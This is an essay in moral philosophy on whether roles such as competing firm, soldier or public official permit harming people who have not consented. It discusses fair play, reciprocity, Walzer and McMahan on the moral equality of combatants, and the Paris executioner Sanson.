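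Both plants stand upwind of a town of 5,000 people, who have no part in the association or the contract. Running one plant this hard for a year creates a one-in-1,000 chance of an ammonia leak that would kill 50 residents. With two plants, the chance of a leak is about one in 500, and the expected number of deaths is 0.1 (2 × 1/1,000 × 50). If everyone in the town is equally exposed, each resident's risk of dying is about one in 50,000.

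Birch loses the contract, its $10 million and two of its best engineers. If Birch complains, Alder can reply that Birch knew the rules, signed them and could have stayed out. Alder can add that Birch bid because the odds were good, and that Birch was hiding its costs and trying to hire Alder's engineers. So consent and fair play both support a permission between the firms.

Neither consent nor fair play supports a permission to endanger the town. The residents didn't sign the rules and had no chance to refuse them. Those who have lived near the plants long enough may have expected the danger, but that isn't consent. The residents didn't seek the contract and won't share in the winner's profit, so they aren't trying to keep the benefits of the contest while avoiding its burdens. The rivalry that answers Birch's complaint has doubled the town's risk. A public authority might be entitled to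 accept that risk on the residents' behalf, but then the permission would come from its authority and not from the competition.

### Benefits nobody asked for

Alder and Birch could reply that the town isn't outside the game. Competition among firms like theirs makes fertilizer cheaper, which makes food cheaper, and company taxes help pay for the town's roads and hospital. On this view, people who live off a competitive economy all their lives owe it some tolerance when it endangers them, and would be free-riding if they objected. This is different from arguing that competition does enough good overall to outweigh the danger.

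Robert Nozick attacked this kind of reasoning in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in passages that Simmons quotes. In one example, your neighbours set up a public-address system and assign each of the neighbourhood's 365 adults, including you, a day of the year to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen, and after 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thought you didn't have to give up the day, since you might have preferred to have neither the entertainment nor the duty. In another example, people thrust books into your house and then demand payment.

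Nozick added that, at the very least, a person's benefits from a scheme should exceed the burden of her share. The town may not pass even this test. Suppose competition in fertilizer saves each resident $40 a year on food. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it decides which safety measures are worth paying for. At that rate, a one-in-50,000 risk of death counts as a $260 loss. If the saving were $400, the benefit would exceed the burden, but the residents could still object that nobody had asked them.

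Simmons defends fair play against Nozick, but his defence doesn't help the firms. He argues that the principle binds only people who accept benefits, either by trying to get them or by taking them willingly and knowingly. Jones did this when he walked to the well. You could have avoided the broadcasts only by staying indoors with the windows shut, so hearing them didn't mean you had accepted them. Simmons calls such benefits "open". He thinks people can accept them, but only if they understand that a cooperative scheme provides them and don't think the burdens of the scheme too great.

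Cheaper food is largely an open benefit, because the town's residents have to eat and can't easily avoid food grown with fertilizer. Many of them probably know nothing about the contest between Alder and Birch, and those who do may think cheaper food doesn't justify the danger. An engineer who reads the safety reports and then takes a well-paid job at Alder's plant may have accepted the risk, but her children, who live downwind, have not.

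Some people will find Simmons too lenient. In another of his examples, Willie enjoys living in a tidy neighbourhood but refuses to do his share of the gardening, saying he would rather have an ugly neighbourhood than do the work. Simmons admits that many of us would call Willie a free-rider, but thinks we would be mistaken. He compares Willie to a salesman who works in the neighbourhood every day and enjoys the same view, but whom nobody would expect to garden. Even if Simmons is wrong about this, Willie owes his neighbours only a few hours of weeding, and that doesn't oblige him to let them store explosives next to his flat.

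### Risks that people impose on one another

The firms are right that people can't live near one another without creating some danger. We don't think a careful driver needs the consent of every pedestrian she passes. Yet about 40,000 people die on American roads in a typical year, or roughly one in 8,500 people. That is about six times the yearly risk to each resident of the town, so the size of the risk can't be the only thing that makes the firms' conduct harder to justify.

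Driving is easier to justify because the risks are largely reciprocal. Each careful driver exposes others to about as much danger as they expose her to, and most drivers would rather have the freedom to drive, with its dangers, than have nobody drive. If she said that other careful drivers wronged her just by driving near her, she would have to admit that she wronged them too. This argument depends on her claiming the same freedom for herself, so it doesn't require her to have consented or to have accepted benefits from a scheme.

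In 1972, the legal scholar George Fletcher made reciprocity central to a theory of accident law. He argued that victims should be able to recover damages when the risk that harmed them was greater in degree than the risks they imposed in return and of a different order. Two pilots flying near each other create similar risks for each other, but the people in the houses below create no such risk for the pilots.

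Driving isn't perfectly reciprocal. A blind man who never drives faces danger from cars but creates little himself. He gains from ambulances, buses and deliveries, but this is the argument from benefits again. That argument is stronger in his case than in the town's, because he would find it very hard to live without traffic, while the town could easily do without a contest run at high pressure. Even so, the imbalance gives drivers a reason to take special care around him and legislators a reason to make drivers carry insurance.

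Alder and Birch might say that different risks even out over a lifetime, because the residents drive, light bonfires and keep dogs, and people elsewhere put up with those dangers. This may well be true of small risks spread widely across a society. It is much less plausible for residents who live beside two hazardous plants while the owners live two hundred miles away.

Reciprocity also does not justify everything people do on the roads. Two people who race their cars through a town at night have each accepted the danger the other creates. The drivers they pass create only the danger that careful driving involves, but the racers expose them to far more.

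## Soldiers and the moral equality of combatants

Soldiers in opposing armies put each other in roughly equal danger, under rules that bind both sides. Many people conclude that a soldier who follows those rules does nothing wrong by fighting, even if his country should never have gone to war. If they are right, a soldier's role can permit him to kill people who are only defending their homes.

The idea is much older than modern armies. In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, a soldier says before the battle of Agincourt that if the king's cause is wrong, "our obedience to the King wipes the crime of it out of us". McMahan, in *On the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2006), points out that the soldier thinks he won't have committed a crime, so he isn't asking anyone to excuse one.

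### Walzer's doctrine

The political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the idea that combatants are morally equal its standard modern form in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He worked in the tradition of just war theory, which separates the justice of a war from the justice of how soldiers fight it. Justice in going to war, or *jus ad bellum*, requires a just cause, such as self-defense, and requires that war be a necessary and proportionate way to pursue it. Justice in fighting, or *jus in bello*, requires soldiers to attack only combatants and military targets, spare prisoners, and avoid harming civilians out of proportion to the military advantage.

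Walzer held that whether a war is just and whether it is fought justly are "logically independent" judgments (quoted in Lang 2011, *Excuses for the Moral Equality of Combatants*). An army with a just cause, such as repelling an invasion, can still murder its prisoners, and an army of conquest can obey every rule of war. On Walzer's view, political leaders answer for the war, and soldiers answer only for how they fight. Soldiers on both sides therefore have an "equal right to kill" one another, a position known as the moral equality of combatants.

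A soldier's right to kill enemy soldiers is only a permission, so they have no duty to let him exercise it and may shoot back. On Walzer's account, as Barry and Christie explain in *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, everyone starts out with a right not to be attacked. A soldier gives up this right because he "has allowed himself to be made into a dangerous man", even if he had little choice, and in return he gains permission to kill other soldiers. Civilians keep their right because they endanger nobody.

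Walzer could thus use one principle to explain why soldiers may kill each other but not civilians. His doctrine also matches international law, under which an ordinary soldier commits no crime merely by fighting in an illegal war.

### McMahan's argument

Jeff McMahan is the best known of the revisionists, philosophers who think that the same moral principles govern killing in war and killing anywhere else. His argument depends on the idea of liability to harm, which means having lost one's claim against a harm through something one has done. It runs roughly as follows:

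1. Posing a threat to someone does not by itself forfeit one's right to life.
2. In particular, people don't forfeit that right by using justified force to defend themselves or others against a wrongful attack.
3. A soldier who fights by the rules for a just cause has normally done nothing else to forfeit it.
4. So an enemy who kills him kills someone who still has a right to life.
5. It is wrong to kill such a person as a means to an unjust end.
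6. So the soldier on the unjust side has no permission to kill him.

McMahan supports the first two premises with the example of a police officer who can stop a murderer only by shooting him. When she takes aim, she becomes a deadly threat to him. If posing a threat were enough to forfeit the right to life, he could shoot her in self-defence without wronging her, but he would be committing another murder. Walzer agreed about such cases and, as Lang notes, thought an armed robber has no right to defend himself against a bank guard who is about to shoot him. Walzer therefore has to explain what makes an invading soldier different from the robber.

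McMahan also argues that a soldier on the unjust side can't fully satisfy even the rules about conduct in war. An act of war is proportionate only if it does enough good to justify the harm. Lichtenberg (2008), in *How to Judge Soldiers Whose Cause is Unjust*, gives the example of a German attack in the Second World War that might have made a Nazi victory more likely. That would not have been a good effect, so it couldn't have justified killing anyone.

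Lichtenberg thinks self-defence can still justify the actions of some soldiers on the wrong side. She quotes the novelist Tim O'Brien, who told his ten-year-old daughter that as a soldier in Vietnam he had wanted "to stay alive". Unlike the robber, the typical soldier did not start the conflict, and the enemy might keep shooting at him even if he laid down his arms.

The self-defense argument is plausible for a soldier who is cornered and can't surrender. But it doesn't cover an ambush or a raid on a barracks where the enemy is asleep, and a soldier who can safely withdraw has no need to shoot. The argument also has little to do with the soldier's role, since a civilian truck driver trapped by the same enemy would have as good a reason to fire back.

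### Boxers and gladiators

Walzer wrote that war is not a crime when soldiers fight freely, "choosing one another as enemies". This suggests that soldiers, like boxers, consent to each other's attacks. Consent can create a permission, so the argument depends on whether soldiers do consent.

McMahan replies that most soldiers don't consent to being killed by the enemy. A farmer who takes up a rifle when foreign tanks enter his village has not agreed to let the invaders kill him. Even if he had, his consent might not make the killing permissible, since it is generally wrong to kill a willing opponent in a duel. McMahan's other objection, which matters most for outsiders, is that an invading army kills the defenders in order to subdue their country, and the defenders can't consent to that on behalf of everyone who lives there.

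Some philosophers see the decision to become a soldier as a form of consent. Thomas Hurka argues that people who volunteer for military service freely permit enemy soldiers to kill them. Yitzhak Benbaji argues that soldiers tacitly accept the rules of war because the rules are fair and benefit all of them, much as a boxer accepts the rules of boxing by entering the ring.

Barry and Christie answer that boxers sign contracts before a fight and touch gloves even before informal sparring. A boxer also has a real way to refuse, whereas soldiers who rejected the rules of war would get indiscriminate war rather than peace. And a defending soldier is more like a man having a picnic in the ring with his family when a boxer climbs in and attacks them, who doesn't accept the rules of boxing by hitting back.

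Perhaps it is enough that soldiers would have agreed to such rules before knowing which side of a future war they would be on. McMahan thinks they would do better to agree to fight only when they could reasonably believe their cause was just, since there would then be fewer wars and fewer of them would die. Lazar (2010) argues in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* that if soldiers fought only when the justice of the cause was obvious, some just wars would go unfought. He suggests that the interventions in Kosovo and Sierra Leone might never have happened. But even if Lazar is right about which rule soldiers would choose, their agreement would not bind the people they conquer.

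Walzer also described soldiers who fight without freedom, in "shared servitude". McMahan allows that coercion can create a permission in one kind of case. Suppose two Roman gladiators will both die if they refuse to fight, but if they fight, the winner will live. If they are evenly matched, fighting raises each man's chance of survival from zero to one half. Each has reason to want both of them to fight, and McMahan concludes that each may try to kill the other. The winner doesn't wrong the loser, though the people who forced them to fight do.

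War is seldom like this. Opposing armies hardly ever both execute everyone who refuses to fight, so it is rarely true that more soldiers will survive if they all fight. Unlike the gladiators' fight, a battle may also affect people who aren't fighting, for example by deciding who rules a country.

### Threats from one's own side

If someone threatens to kill you unless you kill a stranger, the stranger still has a claim not to die for your sake. McMahan therefore thinks that threats can excuse a soldier who fights in an unjust war, to a degree that depends on their severity, but can't justify what he does.

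Duress excuses some soldiers much more than others. Lazar notes that Iraqi conscripts faced the death penalty for desertion during both Gulf Wars. A volunteer in a democratic country might go to prison or lose his career for refusing to fight. These are serious penalties, but they seem a poor reason to kill someone.

Lichtenberg discusses Drazen Erdemovic, a soldier who resisted an order to shoot civilians at Srebrenica and obeyed only when he faced death for refusing. His refusal would have saved nobody. An international tribunal in The Hague convicted him nonetheless, following the rule that duress is no defence to murder. Lichtenberg thinks that if duress ever excuses killing, it did so here. Many people would hesitate to blame him much, but hardly anyone would say he was morally permitted to shoot.

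Walzer has to agree that a threat of death did not permit Erdemovic to shoot civilians, because the rules of conduct forbid soldiers to massacre them whatever their commanders threaten. If a threat of death can't permit a soldier to break those rules, it is hard to see how a milder threat could permit him to kill people who are defending their country.

### Not knowing whether the war is just

Most soldiers on the unjust side believe that their cause is just. They often have little time to think about it, and their governments may be hiding the relevant facts. On one account, a person acts permissibly if her mistaken beliefs are reasonable and the act would have been justified had they been true. If soldiers can reasonably trust their governments about war, soldiers on both sides act permissibly on this account.

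McMahan does not dispute this account of permissibility, although he warns that it could permit a badly misled teenager to carry out a suicide bombing. His main objection is that trusting the government about a war is usually unreasonable. A shopper can reasonably trust a label about the price of soap, but someone who is about to kill strangers should demand much better evidence.

McMahan, in *Collectivist Defenses of the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2007), adds an argument from the history of war. Most just war theorists think that at most one side in a war can be just, and that sometimes neither is. Suppose there have been 100 wars, each between two countries, and 30 of them were unjust on both sides. Then 130 of the 200 sides were fighting unjustly (70 + 2 × 30), or 65 per cent. A soldier who knows only that his government has ordered him to fight should therefore think it more likely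 than not that his war is unjust. Soldiers usually know more than this, and McMahan allows that a Swiss soldier might reasonably trust his government because of Switzerland's long record of neutrality.

The sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria thought that subjects who doubted whether a war was just should fight, because otherwise they risked betraying their country to its enemies. McMahan replies that one soldier's refusal is unlikely to lose a war. A soldier who fights in an unjust war will kill innocent people, whereas one who refuses to fight in a just war will fail to protect some innocent people from others, which most of us think is less bad.

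Lazar thinks this makes refusal look safer than it is. Soldiers have duties to protect their families and fellow citizens, and failing in such a duty can be almost as bad as doing the harm oneself. He concludes that uncertainty excuses many more soldiers than McMahan admits. This seems right, especially for people whose own towns are under attack. But Lazar says he is defending an excuse for risking wrongdoing, not a justification.

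Some honest mistakes arguably do more than excuse the person who makes them. Barry and Christie describe a man named Young, who in New York in 1962 saw two middle-aged men beating a youth and tried to rescue him. The men were plain-clothes detectives making an arrest, and one of them broke a leg in the struggle. Young did what we would want people to do on the evidence he had, and it seems grudging to say only that we forgive him. Barry and Christie suggest that some soldiers on the unjust side may be in a similar position, such as a North Korean soldier whose government has taught him since childhood that he is defending his country.

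If so, these soldiers have a kind of permission, but it depends on their evidence and not on their role, since Young was an ordinary passer-by. The detective kept his claim not to have his leg broken, despite Young's good intentions. Unlike Walzer's doctrine, this permission would not cover a soldier who knows that his war is unjust. Walzer seems to have been uneasy about such soldiers. Barry and Christie point out that he sympathised with General Eisenhower, who refused to receive a captured German general because he blamed the German for taking part in the war at all.

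### Acting as a member of a group

In *The Difference Uniforms Make* (2005), Christopher Kutz defended equality on grounds that would apply even to soldiers who know what they are doing. He argued that war changes a soldier's relation to his enemy because each acts towards the other as a member of a group. Joining together in politics, he wrote, can make "impunible what would otherwise be criminal". The group must have some internal order, a political aim and a reasonable prospect of achieving it.

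McMahan calls the idea that people can gain a permission to harm others by organising themselves politically "moral alchemy". If ten villagers may not drive the people of the next village off their land, electing a council and voting to do it doesn't entitle them to. Having a political aim doesn't entitle them either, since creating an ethnically pure state is a political aim. Their neighbours' right to life can't depend on how the attackers have organised themselves.

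Kutz claimed less than Walzer. He denied that the privilege to kill is "a moral permission attaching to the individual soldier", and he accepted that someone who kills in an unjust war wrongs his victims. On his view, the privilege is mainly an immunity from punishment, and even so, it can be just to prosecute soldiers who fought on the aggressor's side when the injustice of the war is clear. Daniel Zupan, who defends a similar view, concedes that a soldier who really knew his war was unjust could probably not justify fighting in it.

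### Estlund on obeying a legitimate state

Estlund argues in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007) that, under the right conditions, soldiers have a duty to obey orders to fight, including orders to kill, even when the war is unjust. That duty would imply a permission. Estlund thinks that when a state has good procedures for deciding whether a war is just, a soldier would be wrong to substitute his own verdict for the state's, and that his participation is then "sanitized precisely because he was following orders" (quoted in Barry and Christie).

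*Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* sets strict conditions: the soldier must be a citizen of a democratic state whose laws and policies tend to track what ought to be done, and the order must result from an honest mistake about the justice of the war. A government that lies its way into a war hasn't made an honest mistake, so its soldiers get no permission from its orders. Estlund accepts that declarations of war have often lacked the authority his argument requires. His view therefore doesn't defend moral equality in Walzer's sense, which would also cover the soldiers of a dictator.

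Prisons provide the most helpful comparison. McMahan grants that a jailer should not release a prisoner he knows to be innocent, but should seek his freedom by legal means. Courts decide guilt by an impartial procedure that is more reliable than one jailer's opinion. But McMahan finds it hard to accept that an executioner who could help the same man escape would be justified in executing him. He also denies that any country decides on war by a procedure as careful as a trial. In the United States, for example, the Johnson administration treated a vague congressional resolution about the Gulf of Tonkin as authority for the war in Vietnam.

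Better procedures could in principle meet that objection, but it is harder to see how they could answer the complaint of the people who are attacked. The prisoner lives under the court that convicted him and gets some protection from it, whereas the soldiers of an invaded country have no such connection with the parliament that voted for the invasion. McMahan argues that when an institution malfunctions, the people who run it and benefit from it should bear the resulting harm, and that it would be unjust for them to impose it on foreigners.

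This problem has become central to the debate. Renzo (2018), in *Political Authority and Unjust Wars*, argues that soldiers of a legitimate state acting in good faith have a pro tanto duty to obey, one that other reasons can outweigh. Renzo (2025) considers the question especially pressing when the victims are not subject to the authority that gave the order. Kutz, commenting on Renzo, separates whether an obedient soldier had a duty to follow the order from whether he is culpable and whether a court could legitimately punish him. A good state's honest mistake may well count in the soldier's favour on some of these points. But he owes the duty to obey to his fellow citizens, and like the order that sent Raz's soldier to take the van, it doesn't explain what happened to the victim's claim.

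Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, emphasises that some wars are well worth winning, and that we should hope commanders in those wars can count even on soldiers who disagree about whether the cause is just. This is a good reason to want disciplined armies, but McMahan doubts that selective refusal would harm them much. Groups of Israeli soldiers refused to serve in Lebanon in 1982 and in the occupied territories twenty years later, and he sees no sign that this weakened Israel's ability to defend itself. He adds that history contains far more examples of people willing to fight in unjust wars than of people unwilling to fight in just ones.

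### Lazar's dilemma

McMahan's critics have had more success against his account of whom soldiers may kill. He holds that a person is liable to be attacked if she is morally responsible for a threat of unjustified harm. The responsibility can be slight, since she need only have made a voluntary choice that foreseeably contributed to the threat. Lazar gives the example of a gunsmith who legally sells a gun to a man without knowing that he means to attack his former boss. She is blameless, but on this test she is responsible for the threat to some degree.

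Lazar argues that the test can't be set at a level that gives acceptable results for both soldiers and civilians. Many soldiers contribute little to an unjust war. A Nimitz-class aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 but carries only 60 to 80 aircraft, and much of the crew cooks, cleans and does repairs. According to a disputed study by S. L. A. Marshall, only 15 to 25 per cent of Allied soldiers in the Second World War who could have fired their weapons did so. If liability requires a high degree of responsibility, many soldiers on the unjust side will not be liable. Soldiers on the just side can't tell which ones, so they can't fight without killing people who have a right to life.

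If a low degree of responsibility is enough for liability, nearly all the soldiers are liable, but so are many civilians, who pay the taxes that buy the weapons, vote for the government, or teach future gunners mathematics. Lazar imagines a country that can win a just war conventionally but would lose 20,000 of its own people. It could instead destroy the enemy's economic and political centres, which would kill 72,000 adults and 18,000 children but nobody on its own side. If the adults are all liable, their deaths don't count against the plan. Only the deaths of the 18,000 children are then weighed against the 20,000 lives saved, so destroying the centres is the better option.

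Strawser, in *Walking the Tightrope of Just War* (2011), defends McMahan on both points. If a stranger runs at you with a knife, you may defend yourself without knowing his life story, and he thinks a Polish soldier facing the German invasion had similar evidence about the man in front of him. But most civilians contribute so little and so indirectly that an attacker could hardly ever know that killing them was necessary to stop the war.

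Strawser's answer works well for riflemen in an invading army but less well for the ship's cook, whose contribution may be no more direct than an arms factory worker's. It also makes the taxpayer's safety depend partly on whether killing her would be useful. In Lazar's example it would be, yet most of us think that bombing her would still be wrong.

The dilemma is a serious problem for McMahan's view, but it doesn't support Walzer's. If many soldiers on the unjust side are not liable, soldiers on the just side have fewer permissions than people suppose, and those on the unjust side still have none. Lazar himself thinks McMahan's objections to moral equality are probably insurmountable.

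### Equal in law

McMahan wants the law to treat just and unjust combatants the same. In passages quoted in *Licensed to Kill* (Otsuka 2011), he argues that nearly everyone who fights claims to be in the right, so unjust combatants would also do whatever the law permitted only just ones to do. He also opposes punishing soldiers merely for taking part in an unjust war, because the victors would punish the defeated whoever was in the right, and soldiers who expected punishment would be slower to surrender.

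*Killing in War and the Moral Equality Thesis* (Finkelstein 2016) argues that the rule of law could not apply in war without moral equality between combatants. But if McMahan is right, equal legal rights are enough, since a soldier can act wrongly within his legal rights, like a landlord who evicts a family on Christmas Eve.

Otsuka thinks the law makes more moral difference than this. The murderer who shoots the police officer is breaking a just law, whereas the unjust combatant is using a licence that McMahan himself considers justified. He thinks punishing ordinary German soldiers after the Second World War would have been wrong even if it had none of the bad effects McMahan fears, because they had acted within that licence. On his view, soldiers on both sides have a moral right not to be punished if they follow the rules.

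That may be correct, but immunity from punishment is not permission to do the act. Otsuka agrees. He describes a German conscript who comes to realise that his side is fighting an unjust war, and who would therefore do wrong by continuing to support it. The conscript's comrades were supporting the same cause to the same extent, so if they hadn't realised it was unjust, their ignorance gave them at best an excuse.

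### Civilians

Enemy soldiers carry weapons under rules that let them shoot back. Most civilians have no such permission and have done little or nothing to threaten anyone, and young children cannot have done anything to become liable to attack. Civilians are the clearest outsiders in war, but nearly all the arguments for moral equality concern what soldiers may do to one another.

The laws of war forbid soldiers ever to target civilians, whichever side is in the right. McMahan thinks that a few civilians could in principle be liable to attack, but he supports a legal ban without exceptions because armies would abuse any exception. Soldiers may attack military targets even when they know the attack will also kill civilians, but *Just War Theory, Legitimate Authority, and Irregular Belligerency* explains that the harm must be proportionate to the military advantage gained.

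Suppose two air forces each plan to bomb a railway bridge. Each raid will kill ten civilians in nearby houses and delay the enemy's reinforcements by a week. The law treats the raids alike because the military advantage is the same. But the defenders need the week to evacuate 3,000 people whom the enemy means to massacre, while the invaders need it to finish conquering their neighbour. The defenders' pilot can tell the families of the dead that the raid saved thousands of lives, which is the kind of reason that could justify the deaths, even if the families don't accept it. The invaders' pilot can't offer a reason of that kind, because his raid only helped his country conquer theirs.

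Walzer's account of how soldiers acquire their licence can't justify the invaders' pilot in endangering the people in the houses. He may have traded his own immunity for permission to kill other soldiers, but those people made no such trade. Any permission to endanger them must come from the good the raid does, and the raid only harms them and their country.

Soldiers on the unjust side sometimes have a good aim. Lang reports the suggestion that they may fight to protect their own civilians, whom the other side's bombs would kill as a side effect. McMahan replies that the bombs would not be falling if these soldiers had not gone to war, so they should normally protect their civilians by stopping. If there were no time to stop, a gunner might still be justified in shooting down a bomber to save a school, but a teacher who got to the gun first would have the same justification.

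A just aim does not permit everything either. Paul Tibbets flew the plane that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. He was following orders in a war that the United States had good reason to fight, but neither fact made the people of Hiroshima a legitimate target. Otsuka thinks a court should have convicted him of a war crime, because the law of war already prohibited killing civilians to make their government surrender.

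If the permission to kill in war depends on the aim and the means, people not acting as soldiers should sometimes have it too. McMahan accepts this, and thinks that volunteers from any country could permissibly have organised a military force to stop the genocides in Bosnia and Rwanda without orders from any government. He still holds that people should normally wait for proper authority before going to war, because the danger of mistakes is so great. On this view, being a soldier mostly adds restrictions, since a soldier must wait for orders and keep the rules even when his cause is just.

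The role may still affect what a soldier can reasonably believe. The defenders' pilot can't find out whether destroying the bridge will save anyone, and he may have to trust commanders who know more than he does. This can justify his flying the mission without checking every fact, much as a surgeon relies on a laboratory's test results. But his trust can help justify the raid only if the commanders have good reasons for it. If the invaders' pilot trusts his commanders just as sincerely, he may have an excuse, but the people in the houses still have a claim not to be bombed.

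## Public officials and legitimate authority

Judges, jailers and police officers, unlike an invading army, mostly use force on people who live under the law they enforce. If a burglar's neighbour locked him in a cell for three years, it would be kidnapping, yet few people think a jailer who does the same acts wrongly. Public office therefore seems to be the strongest candidate for a role that allows its holder to harm people who haven't agreed to it.

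The burglar may have lost part of his claim to freedom by breaking into a house, but this can't explain every permissible arrest. Suppose a police officer arrests a woman who closely matches the description of a robber, and releases her six hours later when a shop's camera shows someone else. She had done nothing to lose any of her claim to freedom. Most of us still think the officer acted permissibly if he had good grounds for suspicion, so he must have some authority over her that a passer-by lacks.

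### What permits a jailer

We can see where the jailer's permission comes from by varying his circumstances. Suppose the government never published the law that the burglar broke. Or suppose the judge chose the verdict before the hearing, no higher court could correct it, and nobody could sue or vote out the people responsible. Or suppose the jailer's colleagues drove into a neighbouring country and seized a man for something that is legal there. In each case the jailer has the same uniform, keys and instructions, but he looks much more like a kidnapper.

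The conditions matter because they let the jailer justify the imprisonment to the prisoner. He can tell a burglar that the burglar could have known and obeyed the law, that he had a chance to dispute the evidence and to appeal, and that the same law protects him from other burglars. Some conditions matter more than others. A country with a slow appeal system may still imprison murderers, but if the trial was rigged, the jailer can offer the prisoner almost no justification.

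The permission to imprison a burglar comes from the court's authority over him and the fairness of its procedure. An official's role determines who may act on that permission. A neighbour who sat through the trial and agrees with the sentence still may not lock the burglar in a cellar. If anyone could carry out a sentence, the burglar might be made to serve it twice, and inspectors would not know where to find him.

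An institution that meets such conditions is legitimate, meaning it has the standing to make rules that bind people even when a particular rule is flawed. A judge may therefore apply a statute she thinks too harsh, and a jailer may hold someone a fair court convicted by mistake. The innocent prisoner still has a complaint, and the state owes him release and compensation when it discovers the error.

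### The executioner of Paris

Charles-Henri Sanson's career is close to a historical test of this view, because he kept the same job while the institutions around it changed. He was born in 1739 into a family of executioners. According to The Paris Review's *The Bloody Family History of the Guillotine*, he took over his sick father's duties at fifteen and, while still a teenager, took part in the last quartering in French history, that of a man who had tried to kill Louis XV. He formally inherited the post in 1778.

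In December 1789 France's National Assembly debated whether executioners could be full citizens. One member, the Abbé Maury, said that good men naturally shudder at someone who murders his fellow creatures. Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, wrote to the Assembly that it must either let crime go unpunished or accept "that an executioner is needed to punish it".

Sanson was the first to use the guillotine, in April 1792, and he executed Louis XVI with it the following January. Marie Antoinette, Danton and Robespierre followed. In the twelve months of the Terror, according to The Paris Review, he had orders to execute more than 2,000 people. On 17 June 1794 he had 54 people to execute. A week earlier, a new law had taken away defendants' right to counsel before the Revolutionary Tribunal and left it only two verdicts, acquittal and death. The public prosecutor routinely told Sanson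 in the morning whether to put up the guillotine, before the court had given judgment.

Sanson retired in 1795, after nearly 3,000 executions, and his son succeeded him. Sanson's grandson later published anguished extracts from what he said were his grandfather's diaries, but no diaries survive, so we don't know what Sanson thought of the Terror.

### Sanson's defence

In *Professional Detachment*, Applbaum (1995) supplies the arguments that Sanson might have made in a debate with the journalist Louis-Sébastien Mercier. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the paper summarise the exchanges.

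Mercier first accuses Sanson of killing for money. Sanson answers that doctors and lawyers also take fees, and that he works to high standards, which other executioners are best able to judge. Mercier replies that he needs a reason that would make sense to someone who isn't an executioner. This seems right, especially since the person being executed is also outside the profession.

Sanson then appeals to a division of labour. The tribunal decides who dies, and if he let his own views interfere, he would "substitute arbitrariness for the rule of law". He adds that nobody can coherently approve of capital punishment and condemn the man who carries it out. Mercier disagrees, because people who merely benefit from an execution haven't made a career of killing. Sanson's argument is stronger here. If it is just to execute a murderer, the executioner doesn't wrong him, even if we find the executioner's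 work distasteful. But the argument depends on the sentence being just, or at least on a legitimate court having passed it, so it doesn't justify executing 54 people who had no lawyers.

Mercier also accuses Sanson of killing for any master. Sanson replies that he serves social order, which requires the state to keep a monopoly on violence. He argues that without him there would be mobs, so he is justified in executing even innocent people condemned by an authorised court. He says that only he could execute Robespierre, though any number of vengeful citizens would have killed him.

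Robespierre is a poor example because he had no trial. The Convention had declared him an outlaw, so the tribunal only had to confirm his identity. The argument also treats orderly executions as the alternative to terror, but in 1794 the government used them to terrorise people. Applbaum's Sanson says he would resign if carrying out the state's orders no longer served stability, but the real Sanson stayed until his health failed. Even if the executions prevented riots, an innocent woman facing execution could object that she was being killed to keep other people calm. The officials in Rawls's example who frame an innocent man to deter crime could offer the same justification.

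Sanson's most ingenious argument is that an executioner who refuses the cases he disagrees with becomes an assassin, because he has personally condemned everyone he still kills. Sanson therefore says we should judge a whole life in the role rather than each act.

Mercier replies that he is asking Sanson to refuse some executions the law orders, not to carry out any it doesn't. Sanson could execute prisoners only when the sentence is lawful and involves no gross injustice. A nurse who refuses to give a dose she knows is lethal isn't treating her other patients on a private whim. Under this rule, prisoners' lives would depend partly on one man's conscience, which is somewhat arbitrary. But a prisoner whom Sanson wrongly spared would still be in prison, and the court could review the case.

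### Practice positivism

Sanson could have met every standard of an executioner's trade, with a sharp blade and no delays, on a day when everyone he killed was innocent. Applbaum thinks this is coherent. On his view, which he calls practice positivism, the rules of a role are whatever they happen to be and need not have any moral content. The name recalls legal positivism, which separates what the law is from whether it is good.

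The objection that a true executioner kills only people whom a fair court has condemned doesn't help anyone decide what to do. If only permissible killings count as executions, Sanson would have to work out whether a killing was permissible before he could know whether it was part of his job, so he couldn't use his job to show that it was permissible. The objection also implies that Sanson stopped being an executioner at some point during the Terror, which is an odd way to describe a man who kept the same title, pay and scaffold.

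Practice positivism also implies that a role can demand too little. Applbaum has in mind American health insurers that employ doctors under new terms. If a company's rules don't require its doctors to mention treatments it won't pay for, a doctor can follow the rules perfectly and still leave a patient unaware of a treatment that would help her.

He concludes that public servants have to judge for themselves whether their role and its instructions are legitimate, and that they should sometimes disobey. They can do this without overruling an elected government whenever they disagree with its policy. A clerk who thinks a benefit is too low can still pay it at the legal rate, because the legislature was entitled to set it. If a minister tells her to strike opposition supporters off the electoral roll, she has a different kind of objection, because the order would undermine the fair elections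 that entitle the minister to give orders.

### What office adds and removes

The philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, argues that public office both narrows and widens what its holder may do.

The special morality of public office comes partly from the ordinary morality of obligation. Someone who takes office accepts a duty to serve certain people in certain ways, and gives up some freedom to act on other considerations. But on Nagel's view, taking office can't create a duty to do whatever the job demands, any more than a contract killer's promise can create a duty to kill. A secretary of defence may have to use the power of the office mainly for his own country, but it doesn't follow that he may harm foreigners more freely than anyone else may.

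Nagel thinks obligation can't explain everything, because governments may also do things that no private person may do. Someone who earns $2,000 a year commits robbery if he takes a wallet at gunpoint from someone who earns $100,000. But Nagel thinks the government can legitimately withhold part of the richer person's salary, under threat of prison, and spend it on the poorer person's health care, and that calling this theft wouldn't make it illegitimate. He also thinks the state can sometimes conscript people to fight, though nobody may force a neighbour to help him fight off robbers.

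He explains this by distinguishing two kinds of moral concern, one with what happens and one with what we do to people. Both apply directly to institutions as well as to individuals, but the balance differs. An institution has no private life to protect and serves very large numbers of people, so results count for more and some limits on coercion are weaker. In return, officials must be much more impartial than private people. A mother may favour her daughter when spending her own money, but not when allocating council flats.

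Nagel rejects the claim that citizens consent to taxes or conscription by voting or using public services, calling it "a desperate measure". He thinks a legislature is legitimate partly because voters can remove it and partly because the constitution protects people's rights against it. An official whose job is to pursue results can easily forget that the job is acceptable only because courts and other bodies limit it. By 1794 the French government had largely removed such limits, so Sanson couldn't rely on them.

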